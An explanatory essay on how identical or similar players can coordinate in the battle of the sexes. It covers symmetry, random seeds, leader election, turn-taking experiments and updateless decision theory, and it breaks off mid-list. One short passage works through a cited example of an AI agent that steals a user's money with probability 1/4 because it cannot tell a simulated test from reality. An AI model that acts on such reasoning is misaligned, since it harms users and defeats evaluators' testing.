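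The result also holds approximately if the players' payoffs are nearly equal. If a meeting is worth 51 to one player and 50 to the other, a player who always insists instead of flipping a fair coin raises their expected payoff of about 25 by 1/4.

Without pooling, we can still apply the theorem to A and B indirectly, but it leads to the equilibrium rule. *Symmetry, Equilibria, and Robustness in Common-Payoff Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, points out that some games in which players have different payoffs have the same best responses as a game with one shared payoff. These are called potential games. In the simplest kind, we can give each outcome a score that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone switches. For the battle of the sexes, the score is 2 for either meeting, 1 if both insist and 0 if both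 yield. If both players insist with probability *p*, the expected score is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², which is highest at *p* = 2/3. Players who maximised this score, rather than the payoffs they actually receive, would follow the equilibrium rule.

Two instances of one program may share a payoff because they work for the same agent. In an example from *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, an AI agent given a user's money can invest it for a payoff of 1 or steal it for a payoff of 3. The user first runs the agent in simulation and withholds the money if it steals there, so the agent gets 0. The agent can't tell simulation from reality, so it must steal with the same probability *p* in both. Its expected payoff is (1 − *p*)² + 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/4. Both instances share this payoff, so neither has a reason to deviate.

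Even with a shared payoff, a rule that involves randomising is unstable if both players can change it in different ways. If one taxi becomes slightly more likely to serve the home group, the other does strictly better by serving the work group. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, the best common rule can withstand such changes only if nobody randomises. In games they generated with random payoffs, two to five players and two to five actions per player, the best common rule they found involved randomising in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

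### When the payoffs tell the places apart

A and B need coins only because swapping both the players and the places leaves the payoff table unchanged. The swap would change the table if a meeting at Opera paid A 3 and B 1, while a meeting at Football paid A 1 and B 2.

The game can still be symmetric when the two players' payoffs are unequal, because each player's payoffs can have their own units. Doubling or halving all of A's payoffs doesn't change what A should do. If A gets 4 at Opera and 2 at Football, while B gets 1 at Opera and 2 at Football, halving A's payoffs restores the original game.

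We can rank the two places by the product of the players' payoffs at each, and this ranking doesn't depend on units. Changing one player's units multiplies both products by the same number, so their order stays the same. In the original game, both products are 2, so the places tie. With payoffs of (3, 1) and (1, 2), the products are 3 for Opera and 2 for Football, so Opera ranks first. A ranking by sums can change with the units. The sums here also favour Opera, by 4 to 3, but if we express B's payoffs in units a tenth the size, they favour Football by 21 to 13.

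Two copies could therefore follow the rule "go to the place with the larger product" and meet every time, without using names or coins. But the payoffs don't force them to adopt it. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, imagine that each player asks a game theory consultant for advice. The consultant must recommend an equilibrium, give symmetric actions the same probability, and give symmetric players the same advice. In the original battle of the sexes, these requirements again leave only the mixed equilibrium. In the unequal version, the consultant can recommend Opera, Football or a mixture.

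To choose among these, the players need what Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call a meta-norm, a shared principle that isn't specific to this game. One example is to choose the outcome that is best for everyone, but neither meeting is best for both players here. Another is to compare the products of the two players' payoffs. In a game like this, that amounts to Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance criterion, which favours the equilibrium that players lose more by leaving. Someone who cared about equality might instead choose Football, where the two payoffs are closer. Copies with the same code automatically share a meta-norm, but people who reason alike might not.

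Nash gave an example of this kind in his 1951 paper. The payoffs are (1, 2) and (2, 1) for the two meetings, (−4, −1) if both players insist, and (−1, −4) if both yield. Insisting is therefore riskier for the first player. Nash reported, without giving figures, that empirical tests showed a tendency towards the second player's favourite. Comparing products gives the same answer if we multiply the amounts each player would lose by being the only one to leave a meeting. The products are 5 × 6 = 30 for the second player's favourite and 3 × 2 = 6 for the first player's.

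Payoffs can also single out an option that is nobody's favourite. In a game from *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, two players each pick one of four colours. Matching on yellow, blue or green pays each of them 12, and matching on red pays each of them 10. They can't tell the three better colours apart by their payoffs, so if they choose among those at random, each expects only 4. They do better by both picking red. Similarly, if A and B could also meet at a café worth 0.8 to each of them, they would do better there than by tossing fair coins, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.75.

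Very small differences in payoff are less useful. If the three better colours had payoffs of 11.9, 12 and 12.1, the players could in principle coordinate on the colour with 12.1. But the economist Eric van Damme argued that even slight uncertainty about the payoffs may be enough reason for both to pick red. Copies that receive the same figures don't have this problem, though copies that each estimate the payoffs might rank the colours differently.

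### Finding the symmetries of larger games

A and B have two actions each, so they can find their symmetry by inspection, but this can be difficult in larger games. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* proves that deciding whether a game has any nontrivial symmetry is as hard as deciding whether a network has one. Deciding whether some symmetry exchanges players is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. Both results hold even for two-player games. No known algorithm always solves either problem in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The difficulty comes from the number of actions, and a polynomial-time algorithm exists if each player has only a limited number.

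Finding an equilibrium that respects the symmetries is, in general, as hard as finding any Nash equilibrium. It becomes easier when the actions fall into only a few orbits, as in the battle of the sexes, which has two. In a two-player zero-sum game, players can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time without identifying any symmetries, by looking for the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly over the actions.

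When players share one payoff and can take different parts, they only have to find the largest number in the payoff table. The problem becomes hard when they must act alike, because they then have to search for a good common mixture of actions. Even finding a mixture that is an equilibrium and respects the game's symmetries is as hard as the general problem that gradient descent solves, which is to improve a solution by small steps until no small step helps. In the taxi game, the payoff table shows that the taxis should serve different groups, but not which taxi should serve which group.

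## Breaking symmetry with randomness, messages and history

When A and B can only insist or yield, they meet only if they do opposite things, and a shared program doesn't determine which of them does which. In computer science, symmetry breaking is any process that leads players who start out alike to act differently. Exact copies can't break the symmetry by exchanging messages alone, but they almost always can if they also have independent random numbers. If the game is repeated, players can even do without messages, because they can use what happened on earlier evenings.

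### Why identical machines stay identical

Suppose A and B run the same program, which uses no random numbers, and both receive the same description of the game, which mentions only "your favourite" and "the other's favourite". They may exchange as many messages as they like before the evening.

Both agents start in the same state, so they send the same first message, and each receives the same message it sent. They therefore move to the same new state, so their second messages also match, and so on. If A offers to yield, B makes the same offer at the same time, and if A then accepts B's offer, B also accepts A's. However long they talk, they end up both insisting or both yielding.

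In *Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes on distributed computing, Aspnes proves this for networks of any size. He calls two machines equivalent if they run the same code and each neighbour of one is equivalent to the corresponding neighbour of the other. If equivalent machines are in the same state when a round begins, they receive the same messages during it, so they are in the same state when it ends. By induction, equivalent machines that start in the same state are in the same state after every round.

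The idea comes from the computer scientist Dana Angluin, who in 1980 studied anonymous networks, where every machine runs the same program and none has a name or number. The standard task in such a network is leader election, in which exactly one machine must declare itself the leader. A and B face a two-machine version of this task, where the leader is the player whose preferred option both choose.

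Angluin showed that no program without randomness can elect a leader in an anonymous ring, where each machine is linked to the next in a circle. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, summarise her argument for a ring of four. Machines on opposite sides start in the same state and stay that way. If one declares itself leader, the machine opposite does too, so the program either elects two leaders or never finishes.

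Aspnes's proof shows only that the machines can stay alike if they work in step. If one message arrives late, a rule such as "insist if you hear nothing for a second" might separate A from B, but no program can guarantee that the delays will differ. The proof also assumes that the machines are anonymous. If they had serial numbers, they could let the machine with the largest number win.

### Drawing numbers

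Each player draws its own *n* random bits, reads them as a binary number and sends the number to the other. The player with the higher number insists and the other yields. If the numbers are equal, each player tosses a private fair coin instead, which gives each an expected payoff of 3/4.

With three bits, each number is between 0 and 7, and 8 of the 64 possible pairs are ties, so a tie has probability 1/8. Otherwise the players meet, and each is equally likely to have the higher number, so each expects 3/2. Before the draw, each player therefore expects

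7/8 × 3/2 + 1/8 × 3/4 = 45/32 ≈ 1.41.

With *n* bits the expected payoff is 3/2 − (3/4)/2ⁿ. This is 1.125 for one bit and 1.499 for ten, and it approaches 1.5 as *n* grows. Two players with equal expected payoffs can't do better than 1.5, because their payoffs add up to 3 whichever event they meet at.

No fixed number of bits removes ties altogether. Aspnes argues that if a program using coin tosses always elected a leader by some deadline, it would still succeed if we replaced every machine's tosses with the same fixed sequence. The program would then be deterministic, and Angluin showed that no deterministic program can succeed.

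Without a deadline, the players can keep drawing until their numbers differ. Itai and Rodeh give a procedure of this kind for a ring whose machines know the ring's size. If *a* machines are still competing, each volunteers with probability 1/*a*. A sole volunteer becomes the leader. If several volunteer, only they go on to the next round, and if none do, all *a* try again. For two machines, this means tossing fair coins until exactly one lands heads, which takes two rounds on average. Even in a very large ring, the average is about 2.44 rounds. The procedure could run forever, but the probability that it does is zero.

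### Why the seed matters

These calculations assume that the players' random numbers are independent. If both instances start from the same seed, they draw the same bits and always tie, however many bits they draw. Their fallback coins also land the same way, so they both insist or both yield, and each player always gets 0 instead of 1.41 on average.

Angluin's argument covers this case, because a shared seed is part of the state in which both instances start. Two instances could easily get the same seed by accident, for example if someone copies a running program together with the state of its random number generator. To avoid this, each instance needs to take its seed from something that differs between machines, such as electronic noise in its own hardware.

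A shared seed is harmful here because the players have to do opposite things. If they had common names for the places, they could use the same random number to pick the same place.

### The temptation to pick a high number

The rule "higher number insists" works well once the players have exchanged numbers. The player with the lower number expects the other to insist, so they get 1 by yielding and nothing by insisting. But each player has a reason to cheat at the draw. If one player always announces 7 and the other draws honestly, the cheat expects 7/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 3/4 ≈ 1.84. If both always announce 7, they always tie, and each expects 3/4 again. One player can cheat while the other is honest if the two are merely similar, but not if they are exact copies.

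Players can remove this temptation with a rule that works like rock-paper-scissors. Seven numbers are arranged in a circle, and each number beats the three before it and loses to the three after it. Against an opponent who draws at random, every number wins with probability 3/7, loses with probability 3/7 and ties with probability 1/7, so neither player gains by choosing a number instead of drawing one at random. If the players also settle ties with the equilibrium rule, insisting with probability 2/3, neither can gain by departing from the procedure at any stage. Each player's expected payoff is about 1.38, only slightly less than honest players get from three bits.

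Messages are less effective when they only state what a player intends to do. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, describe a 1987 result by the economist Joseph Farrell on players who announce "I'll insist" or "I'll yield" before they choose. The first player to say "I'll insist" while the other says "I'll yield" gets their favourite. Farrell showed that in equilibrium the players can't be certain of meeting, however many rounds of announcements they have, because both are too eager to claim their favourite. With payoffs of 2 and 1 and a single round, each player says "I'll insist" with probability 4/5, and the round raises each player's expected payoff from 2/3 to 14/15. More rounds bring the payoff closer to 1, but never above it.

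Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, raises a different objection to coordinating through messages. For every rule that assigns the parts, an equally good rule reverses them. For example, the player with the lower number could insist instead of the one with the higher. If A follows one rule and B the other, they choose different options whenever their numbers differ, so they first have to coordinate on a rule. This is a serious problem for strangers but not for copies, because the rule is part of the copies' shared code. Identical code therefore helps here, but only if the copies draw different random numbers.

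### Drawing numbers inside a neural network

Engineers often give every software agent in a team a copy of the same neural network because this makes training more efficient. The agents then have trouble dividing up tasks when they all observe the same thing. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) addresses this by building the random number draw into the network.

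Patil and colleagues' basic test is the XOR game, which is another name for the mismatching game. In a larger version, *n* players must choose *n* different actions to succeed. They call two players homogeneous if they give the same output whenever they receive the same input and the same random bits. According to their theorem, if homogeneous players each draw and broadcast *k* random bits, their probability of success in the larger game equals the probability that all their bit strings differ, since players with different strings can order themselves by string and choose actions by position. For two players this probability is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 7/8 for three bits.

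The theorem holds only if the broadcast bits are the players' sole source of randomness, because the proof assumes that players with identical strings must choose the same action. If they can still toss private fair coins after a tie, they will then choose different actions half the time, which raises the probability of success with three bits from 7/8 to 15/16. With no broadcast, the formula gives a success probability of zero, although independent fair coins would succeed half the time.

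Patil and colleagues credit a 2005 paper by Case and colleagues with showing that players without names need "shared random bits" to coordinate. "Shared" here means that each player draws separate bits and then shows them to the others, not that the players start from a common seed.

Their network design, called Diamond Attention, works as follows:

1. At every time step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it.
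2. Each agent ignores information about any agent with a lower number. The agent with the highest number therefore sees none of its teammates, and the agent with the lowest sees all of them.
3. Every agent sees all of the tasks, whatever its number.

The agent with the highest number can then pick a task without considering the others, and the rest can adapt to the agents with higher numbers than their own. Since the agents process different information, they can act differently even though their networks are identical. The probability of a tie between two numbers is zero.

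Agents with the new design succeeded every time in the XOR game, with both two and three players. Most of the standard methods never succeeded when each agent took its most probable action. When agents instead chose at random according to the network's probabilities, these methods succeeded 50% of the time with two players and 22% with three, the same as guessing. One other method also succeeded every time, but its agents act in a fixed order, which requires telling them apart first. The new design failed completely when the researchers trained it with two players and tested it with three. With five players, training didn't work at all.

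The researchers also tried two kinds of more realistic task. In one, agents gathered food that reappeared at random places. The network did about as well without the rule for ignoring teammates, presumably because agents at different distances from the food already had different inputs. In the other, agents trained on a small simulated battle and then fought a larger one without further training. They won 49.7% of the larger battles, but none when the researchers removed the rule or replaced it with unstructured random noise.

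The XOR game is the clearest evidence about symmetry because only the random numbers distinguish the players. In the battles, units have different positions, so those results show that a random order can help a team adapt to a new situation, but not that the team needs one to coordinate. All of the agents also trained on a reward shared by the whole team. They had no conflicting preferences, so the experiments leave out the conflict between A and B.

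### A first success as a precedent

Players who meet every evening can break symmetry without sending messages, because each can see what the other did before. The economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller worked this out in 1990 for games without conflict of interest. The players in these games only want to coordinate, but they have no common names for the options, so at first they can only choose at random. Once they succeed, each remembers what they did, and they can follow that precedent.

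Suppose the players have two options each, play twice, and get 1 for each success. If they ignore the first result, they succeed with probability 1/2 in each round, so each expects 1 in total. If they repeat a successful choice and randomise again only after a failure, the probability of success in the second round rises to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and each expects 1.25 in total.

After a success, the players could also both switch to their other option, which works as well as both repeating. If one repeats and the other switches, they are certain to fail after a success, and each expects only 0.75 in total. Bhaskar objects that Crawford and Haller give the players no way to choose between these two conventions. If each player picks a convention at random, each expects the average of 1.25 and 0.75, which is 1, the same as if they had ignored the first round. (Bhaskar's payoff table has 1.5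 in place of 1.25, but his own figure of 3/4 for the second round gives 1.25.) Again, this is a problem for players who merely reason well, but not for copies whose code already contains one of the conventions.

### How a conflict of interest can help

Bhaskar's main result is that a small conflict of interest can determine which convention is better. Suppose A and B play the battle of the sexes on two evenings and meet on the first. On the second evening they could return to the same place, which Bhaskar calls the bourgeois convention, or go to the other place, which he calls the egalitarian convention.

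The choice affects how they behave on the first evening. If they will return to the same place, whoever gets their favourite first gets it twice, for a total of 4 against the other's 2, so both have more reason to insist. If they will switch, each gets 3 in total wherever they meet first. Neither then cares who insists, as long as they meet, so each is content to toss a fair coin.

The equilibria below, one for each convention, are for payoffs of 2 and 1, with both evenings counting equally. Under every convention, players who miss each other on the first evening use the one-evening equilibrium rule on the second.

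| After meeting on the first evening | Probability that each insists on the first evening | Chance of meeting on the first evening | Expected total for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and randomise again | 2/3 | 44% | 1.33 |
| Return to the same place | 5/7 | 41% | 1.62 |
| Go to the other place | 1/2 | 50% | 1.83 |

On a single evening, the fair coin was the best common rule, but each player had a reason to abandon it. The promise to switch removes that reason on the first evening. It also gives rational players a reason to choose the egalitarian convention over the bourgeois one, since each expects a higher payoff from it.

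This works less well over a longer period. Suppose the players meet on infinitely many evenings, and value each evening's payoff at a fraction δ of the previous evening's. Bhaskar shows that if δ is at most 1/2, there is a single best convention: the player who gets their favourite at the first meeting yields on every later evening. When δ is 1/2, all the later evenings together are worth as much as the first, so the players end up even. If the players are more patient, with δ above 1/2, infinitely many schedules give them equal totals, and they again have to choose among equally good conventions.

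### Taking turns

Kuzmics and colleagues start from this point and ask how patient players would choose a schedule. They study "allocation games", in which each player claims one of several unequal prizes. Nobody gets anything unless all the claims differ. With two players and prizes of 2 and 1, this is the battle of the sexes with self-referring labels. Symmetry breaks the first time the players make different claims, because each then knows who claimed what, and a shared strategy can assign them different roles from then on.

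They prove that, for very patient players, an equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy can be fully efficient only if it gives both the same total payoff. Their proof covers strategies in which players randomise in the same way every evening until they first meet. If the first player to insist successfully gets their favourite forever, each player holds out for that position, and they miss each other for many evenings. More patient players mind each lost evening less, but they also hold out longer. With payoffs of 2 and 1, the average payoff per evening approaches only 1 as patience increases. If the players share equally after the first meeting, it approaches 1.5. They therefore have a reason to share equally even if they don't care about fairness.

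Simple alternation isn't quite equal, because the player who gets their favourite first is always slightly ahead. Kuzmics and colleagues show that, for very patient players, it is fairer to let whoever is currently behind have their favourite each evening. This produces the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B. It comes closer to equality than any given repeating pattern, provided the players are patient enough.

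The sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, so a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't produce it. Taking turns needs only three states: randomise, insist and yield. Each player randomises until they first meet, then alternates between insisting and yielding. No strategy with fewer states is efficient for patient players. Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is therefore the obvious choice for players who want an efficient rule and expect others to think of it too.

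### Do people learn to alternate?

To test this, they had students at the California Institute of Technology play in anonymous pairs, using buttons marked H and L for the higher and lower payoff. Once a pair had coordinated, it did so again in 93% of the remaining rounds. The players shared the payoffs almost equally, mostly by taking turns. On a scale where 0 means equal payoffs and 1 means one player got the higher payoff every time, the average was 0.05.

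Groups of three found coordinating much harder. After their first success, they coordinated in 34% of rounds when they saw only their own payoffs, and in 68% when they also saw the others' choices. This suggests that they needed to see where a pattern had gone wrong to repair it.

People don't always find turn-taking so easily. In *Learning to Alternate*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2018) had 20 pairs play a single match of 40 rounds, with payoffs of 15 and 9 for a meeting. By the end, 40% of pairs were alternating every round, 30% had settled on one player's favourite, and 30% did something else. The alternating pairs started after about eight rounds on average. Arifovic and Ledyard had tried to recruit people with little experience of turn-taking games, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier experiment, where each student also played ten matches. Fewer pairs alternated when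 players saw only their own payoffs (29%), and only one pair in 20 did when the payoffs were also unequal between the players.

Arifovic and Ledyard also simulated players who keep a collection of plans, occasionally change one at random, and favour those that would have earned high payoffs so far. Some players began with the plan "insist, then yield, then insist again", which works for taking turns if the other player starts by yielding. When both players began with this plan, they both insisted, then both yielded, and kept failing to coordinate until random changes led one to insist while the other yielded. After 40 rounds, 61% of these pairs were alternating, compared with 91% of pairs in which only one player had begun with the plan.

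## One policy for both roles

Random numbers and past evenings help identical players coordinate by giving them different inputs. If A and B each know their role, their inputs already differ, so under one shared rule A can insist and B can yield. To find such a rule, an instance has to consider what its program would do in the other role as well as its own.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

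An act, such as "go to Opera", is a response to the input an instance has received. A policy, such as "as A, go to Opera; as B, go to Opera", assigns an act to every input the instance might receive. An instance that chooses acts starts from its own role and works out where to go. An instance that chooses policies compares them without considering its role, picks the best one, and then looks up the act it assigns to that role.

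Wei Dai made this the basis of updateless decision theory, or UDT. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the reference pages of the online forum LessWrong, a UDT agent follows the policy that looks best under its prior, the beliefs it held before observing anything. Causal and evidential reasoners instead choose the act that looks best given everything they have learned since.

Choosing a policy and choosing an act can lead to different behavior when other people respond to what sort of agent you are. Suppose Alice threatens to beat up Bob if he steals from her, and he steals a small amount anyway. Carrying out the threat would now take effort and gain her nothing, so an agent that chooses acts lets the matter go. But if Bob would probably not steal from someone who carries out threats, the policy of carrying them out looks good in advance, because she would rarely have to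 do it. A UDT agent therefore carries out the threat.

An updateless agent can respond to information, because its policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. It is called updateless because its ranking of policies doesn't change when the observations arrive.

### Two numbered copies

Under Dai's first version of the theory, now called UDT1, an agent judged by the prior but still chose one act at a time. He later found a case where this fails. You have been copied, and one copy has received the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses X or Y without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise. The payoffs have the same structure as in the mismatching penny game, but the copies now have different inputs.

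Copy 1 needs to know what copy 2 would do if copy 1 chose X. If copy 2 would also choose X, then by symmetry it would match a choice of Y as well, so both options look worthless. If copy 2 would choose Y, then by symmetry it would answer Y with X, so both options look worth $10. Under either assumption the two options look equally good, so copy 1 might as well choose X. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses X, so they get nothing.

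Dai's solution, UDT1.1, is to rank policies first. A policy maps each number, 1 and 2, to an option, X or Y, so there are four policies. Two give both numbers the same option and earn nothing. The other two, "1 chooses X, 2 chooses Y" and "1 chooses Y, 2 chooses X", earn $10 for each copy. If both copies break this tie by taking the first one listed, copy 1 chooses X and copy 2 chooses Y, so each earns $10.

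McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the two versions formally. Both use a function *M* that gives the probability of each possible history *E* of the world, and a function *U* that gives the value of that history. In UDT1, *M* depends on the input *x* and a possible output *y*, so the agent that has received *x* picks the *y* with the highest value of

Σ *M*(*x*, *y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*), summed over all histories *E*.

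In UDT1.1, *M* depends on a whole mapping *f*, and the agent picks the *f* with the highest value of

Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*).

It then outputs *f*(*x*). The second calculation does not use the input, so two copies with the same *M*, *U* and tie-breaking rule must arrive at the same *f*, whatever numbers they receive.

UDT1 also wins with suitable beliefs, but someone who supplies those beliefs by hand has already solved the coordination problem for the copies. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose Y regardless, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose X regardless. Then copy 1 chooses X and copy 2 chooses Y, so both beliefs are accurate and both copies get $10. The opposite pair of beliefs works equally well, and the description of the game favours neither pair. As McAllister notes, Dai doesn't specify precisely how *M* works.

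Choosing individual acts rather than a whole policy can also lead an agent to a bad outcome, even when there is no tie for the best one. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. A UDT1 agent may take $10 because it expects that it would also have taken $10 after the other result. That expectation can be correct, because the agent would have reasoned the same way in that case. A UDT1.1 agent compares all four policies, finds that taking $20 either way is best, and takes $20.

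### Copies who don't know which they are

*SSA and game theory* (Dai, 2002), a message to an email list, describes two copies of one person who each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. The first copy's choice wins the person a good television (option 1) or a worse one (option 2). The second copy's choice wins a stereo (option 1) or a good television (option 2). The person prefers the good television to the worse one and the worse one to the stereo, but would rather have a good television and a stereo than two televisions.

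A copy that looks only at its own prize should choose option 2. It is equally likely to be either copy, and a half chance of each television beats a half chance of the good television and a half chance of the stereo. If both copies reason this way, the person gets two televisions. Dai had earlier suggested that a copy should think of itself as both copies at once, which favours option 1 and yields the television and the stereo. (The message twice names option 2 where its own payoffs call for option 1.)

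In the 2002 message, Dai replaced this suggestion with game theory. If each copy expects the other to choose option 1, neither gains by switching, so option 1 for both is an equilibrium. Option 2 for both may also be an equilibrium, depending on how much the person values each combination. Dai said the copies can coordinate on the better equilibrium "ahead of time (or implicitly)", but he didn't say how they would do so implicitly. With UDT1.1, copies that share a goal can do this because each can compute the best joint plan alone. This also works for copies that know which one they are and need to act differently.

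Dai gave up the idea of being both players at once because it gives wrong answers when the players have different goals. His example was a prisoner's dilemma in which both prisoners have forgotten who they are. A prisoner who identifies with both would cooperate, which Dai thought was clearly wrong. Whichever prisoner you are, if you expect the other to cooperate, defecting gets you three months instead of a year. A and B face the same difficulty, since each is a separate person with their own favourite.

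### The four policies for the evening

For the battle of the sexes, a policy needs an entry for each role. With two places, there are again four mappings.

| Policy | As A, go to | As B, go to | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both to Opera | Opera | Opera | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both to Football | Football | Football | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each to their own favourite | Opera | Football | 0 | 0 | 0 |
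| Each to the other's favourite | Football | Opera | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the instances rank policies by total payoff, the first two tie for best. Allowing policies that randomise doesn't break the tie. The expected total is 3 times the probability that the instances meet. If an instance in role A goes to Opera with probability *a* and one in role B with probability *b*, they are certain to meet only if *a* and *b* are both 1 or both 0.

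The instances still need to break the tie. If both take the first policy on the list, they meet at Opera. A gets 2 and B gets 1, both more than the 3/4 that each could expect from tossing separate fair coins. B has no reason to deviate, since meeting at Opera is an equilibrium.

If the instances instead each picked one of the tied policies at random, they would pick the same one half the time and expect 3/4 each. That is no better than the fair coin, so the entire improvement from choosing policies comes from breaking the tie in the same way.

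This requires both instances to have the same list of policies in the same order. One program might sort the places alphabetically, which puts Football first, while another keeps the order of the payoff table, which puts Opera first. Both would follow the rule "take the first" and go to different places. Exact copies that receive the same list don't have this problem, but agents that merely follow the same theory might.

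The instances also need either inputs that tell the roles apart or shared names for the places. If they have no shared names but know that one is "A" and the other "B", they can still follow "A insists, B yields". If they have neither, they receive the same input, so a policy has just one entry and the players have to randomise again.

### A goal that doesn't depend on the role

Ranking by total payoff gives A's and B's payoffs equal weight. An instance could rank outcomes this way because it cares about both players, or because it cares only about itself and thinks it is equally likely to have either role. In the second case, its expected payoff from either meeting is 3/2 before it learns its role.

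More generally, let *w* be the weight an instance gives to A's payoff, with 1 − *w* for B's. We can also read *w* as the instance's prior probability of being A. Then:

- "both to Opera" is worth 2*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + *w*;
- "both to Football" is worth *w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 − *w*.

Opera and Football tie only at *w* = 1/2. Opera is better above that value, and Football is better below it. Two instances that share a value of 0.6 will therefore both choose Opera without a tie-breaking rule, as long as they keep that value after they learn their roles.

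An ordinary selfish player changes *w* once it learns its role. A then cares only about A's payoff, so it sets *w* = 1, and B cares only about B's, so it sets *w* = 0. Both still rank the same four policies by the same method, "choose the policy with the highest payoff for me". A picks "both to Opera" and goes to Opera, while B picks "both to Football" and goes to Football. They would meet if they both followed either policy, but they follow different ones, so each gets nothing.

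The agents can run identical code, but the "me" in their goal refers to a different agent in each. Philosophers call such a goal indexical, because which outcomes satisfy it depends on who has it. UDT doesn't allow indexical goals. Its function *U* assigns a value to each whole history of the world, so it can give A's payoff more weight than B's, but it can't change those weights when an instance learns which agent it is.

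Two selfish players who had not yet learned their roles would want to fix a common goal, since each would expect 3/2 instead of 0. This is a reason to build agents with a common goal, or for players to commit to one before they learn their roles. It is a weaker reason for a player who already knows they are B and never made that commitment. That player can agree that the commitment would have been a good idea and still ask why they should now accept Opera rather than hold out for Football. People seem to have indexical goals like these players', so UDT1.1 describes what they might wish they had agreed to more than what they would do.

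### Reaching an equilibrium and selecting one

Even when players have a fixed common goal, choosing a policy makes more equilibria reachable but does not by itself select one. Two button games illustrate this. In both, two copies sit in separate rooms with buttons numbered 1 and 2.

In the first game, each copy gets $100 if both press 1, $200 if both press 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The game has two equilibria in which neither copy randomises. The copies don't need policies to choose between them, because both have received the same input and each can reason that if every copy with this input presses 2, they all get $200.

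In the second game, an experimenter tells each copy which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Each copy gets $500 if both obey, $100 if one obeys and nothing if neither does. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, so the copies don't have to choose between equilibria. But suppose a copy can prove only what happens if every copy with the same input takes a given action. A copy told to press 1 then can't derive its payoff, because the other may have been told to press 2. Ranking whole policies solves this problem, because the policy of obeying yields $500 for each copy.

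The contrast is sharpest for agents that rely on proofs. A UDT1 agent that used probabilities would obey in the second game too, because obeying pays at least $100 and disobeying pays at most $100. It would be indifferent only if it were certain that the other agent would do the opposite of whatever it did. Ranking policies also selects a policy when one has the highest value, as in the example of the $10 and the $20. In the battle of the sexes, it rules out the mixed equilibrium, whose total is only 4/3, but leaves Opera and Football tied. A tie-breaking rule then has to choose between them, and a rule that favoured Football would be just as rational as one that favoured Opera.

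### Agents with different priors

The results above depend on a shared prior. Suppose that two UDT1.1 agents come from different places, and each ranks policies by its own expected payoff before learning its role. One assigns a prior probability of 0.6 to being A, and the other assigns 0.4. The first chooses "both to Opera" and the second "both to Football", so they fail to coordinate whichever of them turns out to be A.

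Learning their roles doesn't help the agents, because they are designed not to revise their rankings in response. A prior could favour a policy of finding out what the other agent believes and adapting to it. But this policy might not look attractive in advance, because a player known to adapt is easy to exploit.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose each agent must choose between two policies before learning anything about the other. A rigid agent insists whatever it learns. A flexible agent finds out whether the other is rigid and, if so, yields. If both are flexible, assume that they settle the matter fairly and expect 3/2 each. Let *r* be an agent's prior probability that the other is flexible. Then:

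- being rigid is worth 2*r*, because a flexible opponent yields and a rigid one doesn't;
- being flexible is worth (1 − *r*) + 3*r*/2 = 1 + *r*/2.

An agent expects to do better by being rigid when *r* is above 2/3. If both agents start with *r* = 0.8, their shared optimism about the other's flexibility makes both rigid, and they miss each other every time. Neither changes course on learning that the other is rigid too, because its policy is to insist regardless. If one of them started with *r* = 0.5 instead, this difference in priors would let them meet at the rigid agent's favourite.

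Exact copies that know they are copies can avoid this, because they would both become rigid or both become flexible, and the payoff is 3/2 if they are flexible and 0 if they are rigid. Other agents may each hurry to commit before learning something that would make them yield. More intelligence might help them find a fair arrangement, but it would also help each of them find ways to get a little more than its share.

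### When an oracle selects the equilibrium

Agents could try to predict each other directly instead of relying on priors. But if each program simulates the other, each simulation contains another, and neither program finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with an oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query about other programs, including those that query the same oracle.

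A query specifies a probability *p* and a program that outputs 0 or 1. The oracle answers 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability above *p*, and 0 if the probability is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer 0 or 1 at random, which prevents contradictions. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so either answer is allowed.

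An agent can use the oracle to find its best act. It rescales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, then builds a test program that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 plus half the difference between the expected payoffs of its two acts. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and the answer determines its act. The test program may refer to the other agent, whose act also comes from the oracle.

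In the battle of the sexes, let 1 stand for Opera and 0 for Football, and divide the payoffs by 2. If A goes to Opera with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, A's test program outputs 1 with probability (1 + 3*q*)/4, and B's with probability 3*p*/4. The first is above 1/2 when *q* > 1/3, and the second when *p* > 2/3. Only three patterns of answers are consistent:

- the oracle always answers "Opera" to both agents;
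- the oracle always answers "Football" to both agents;
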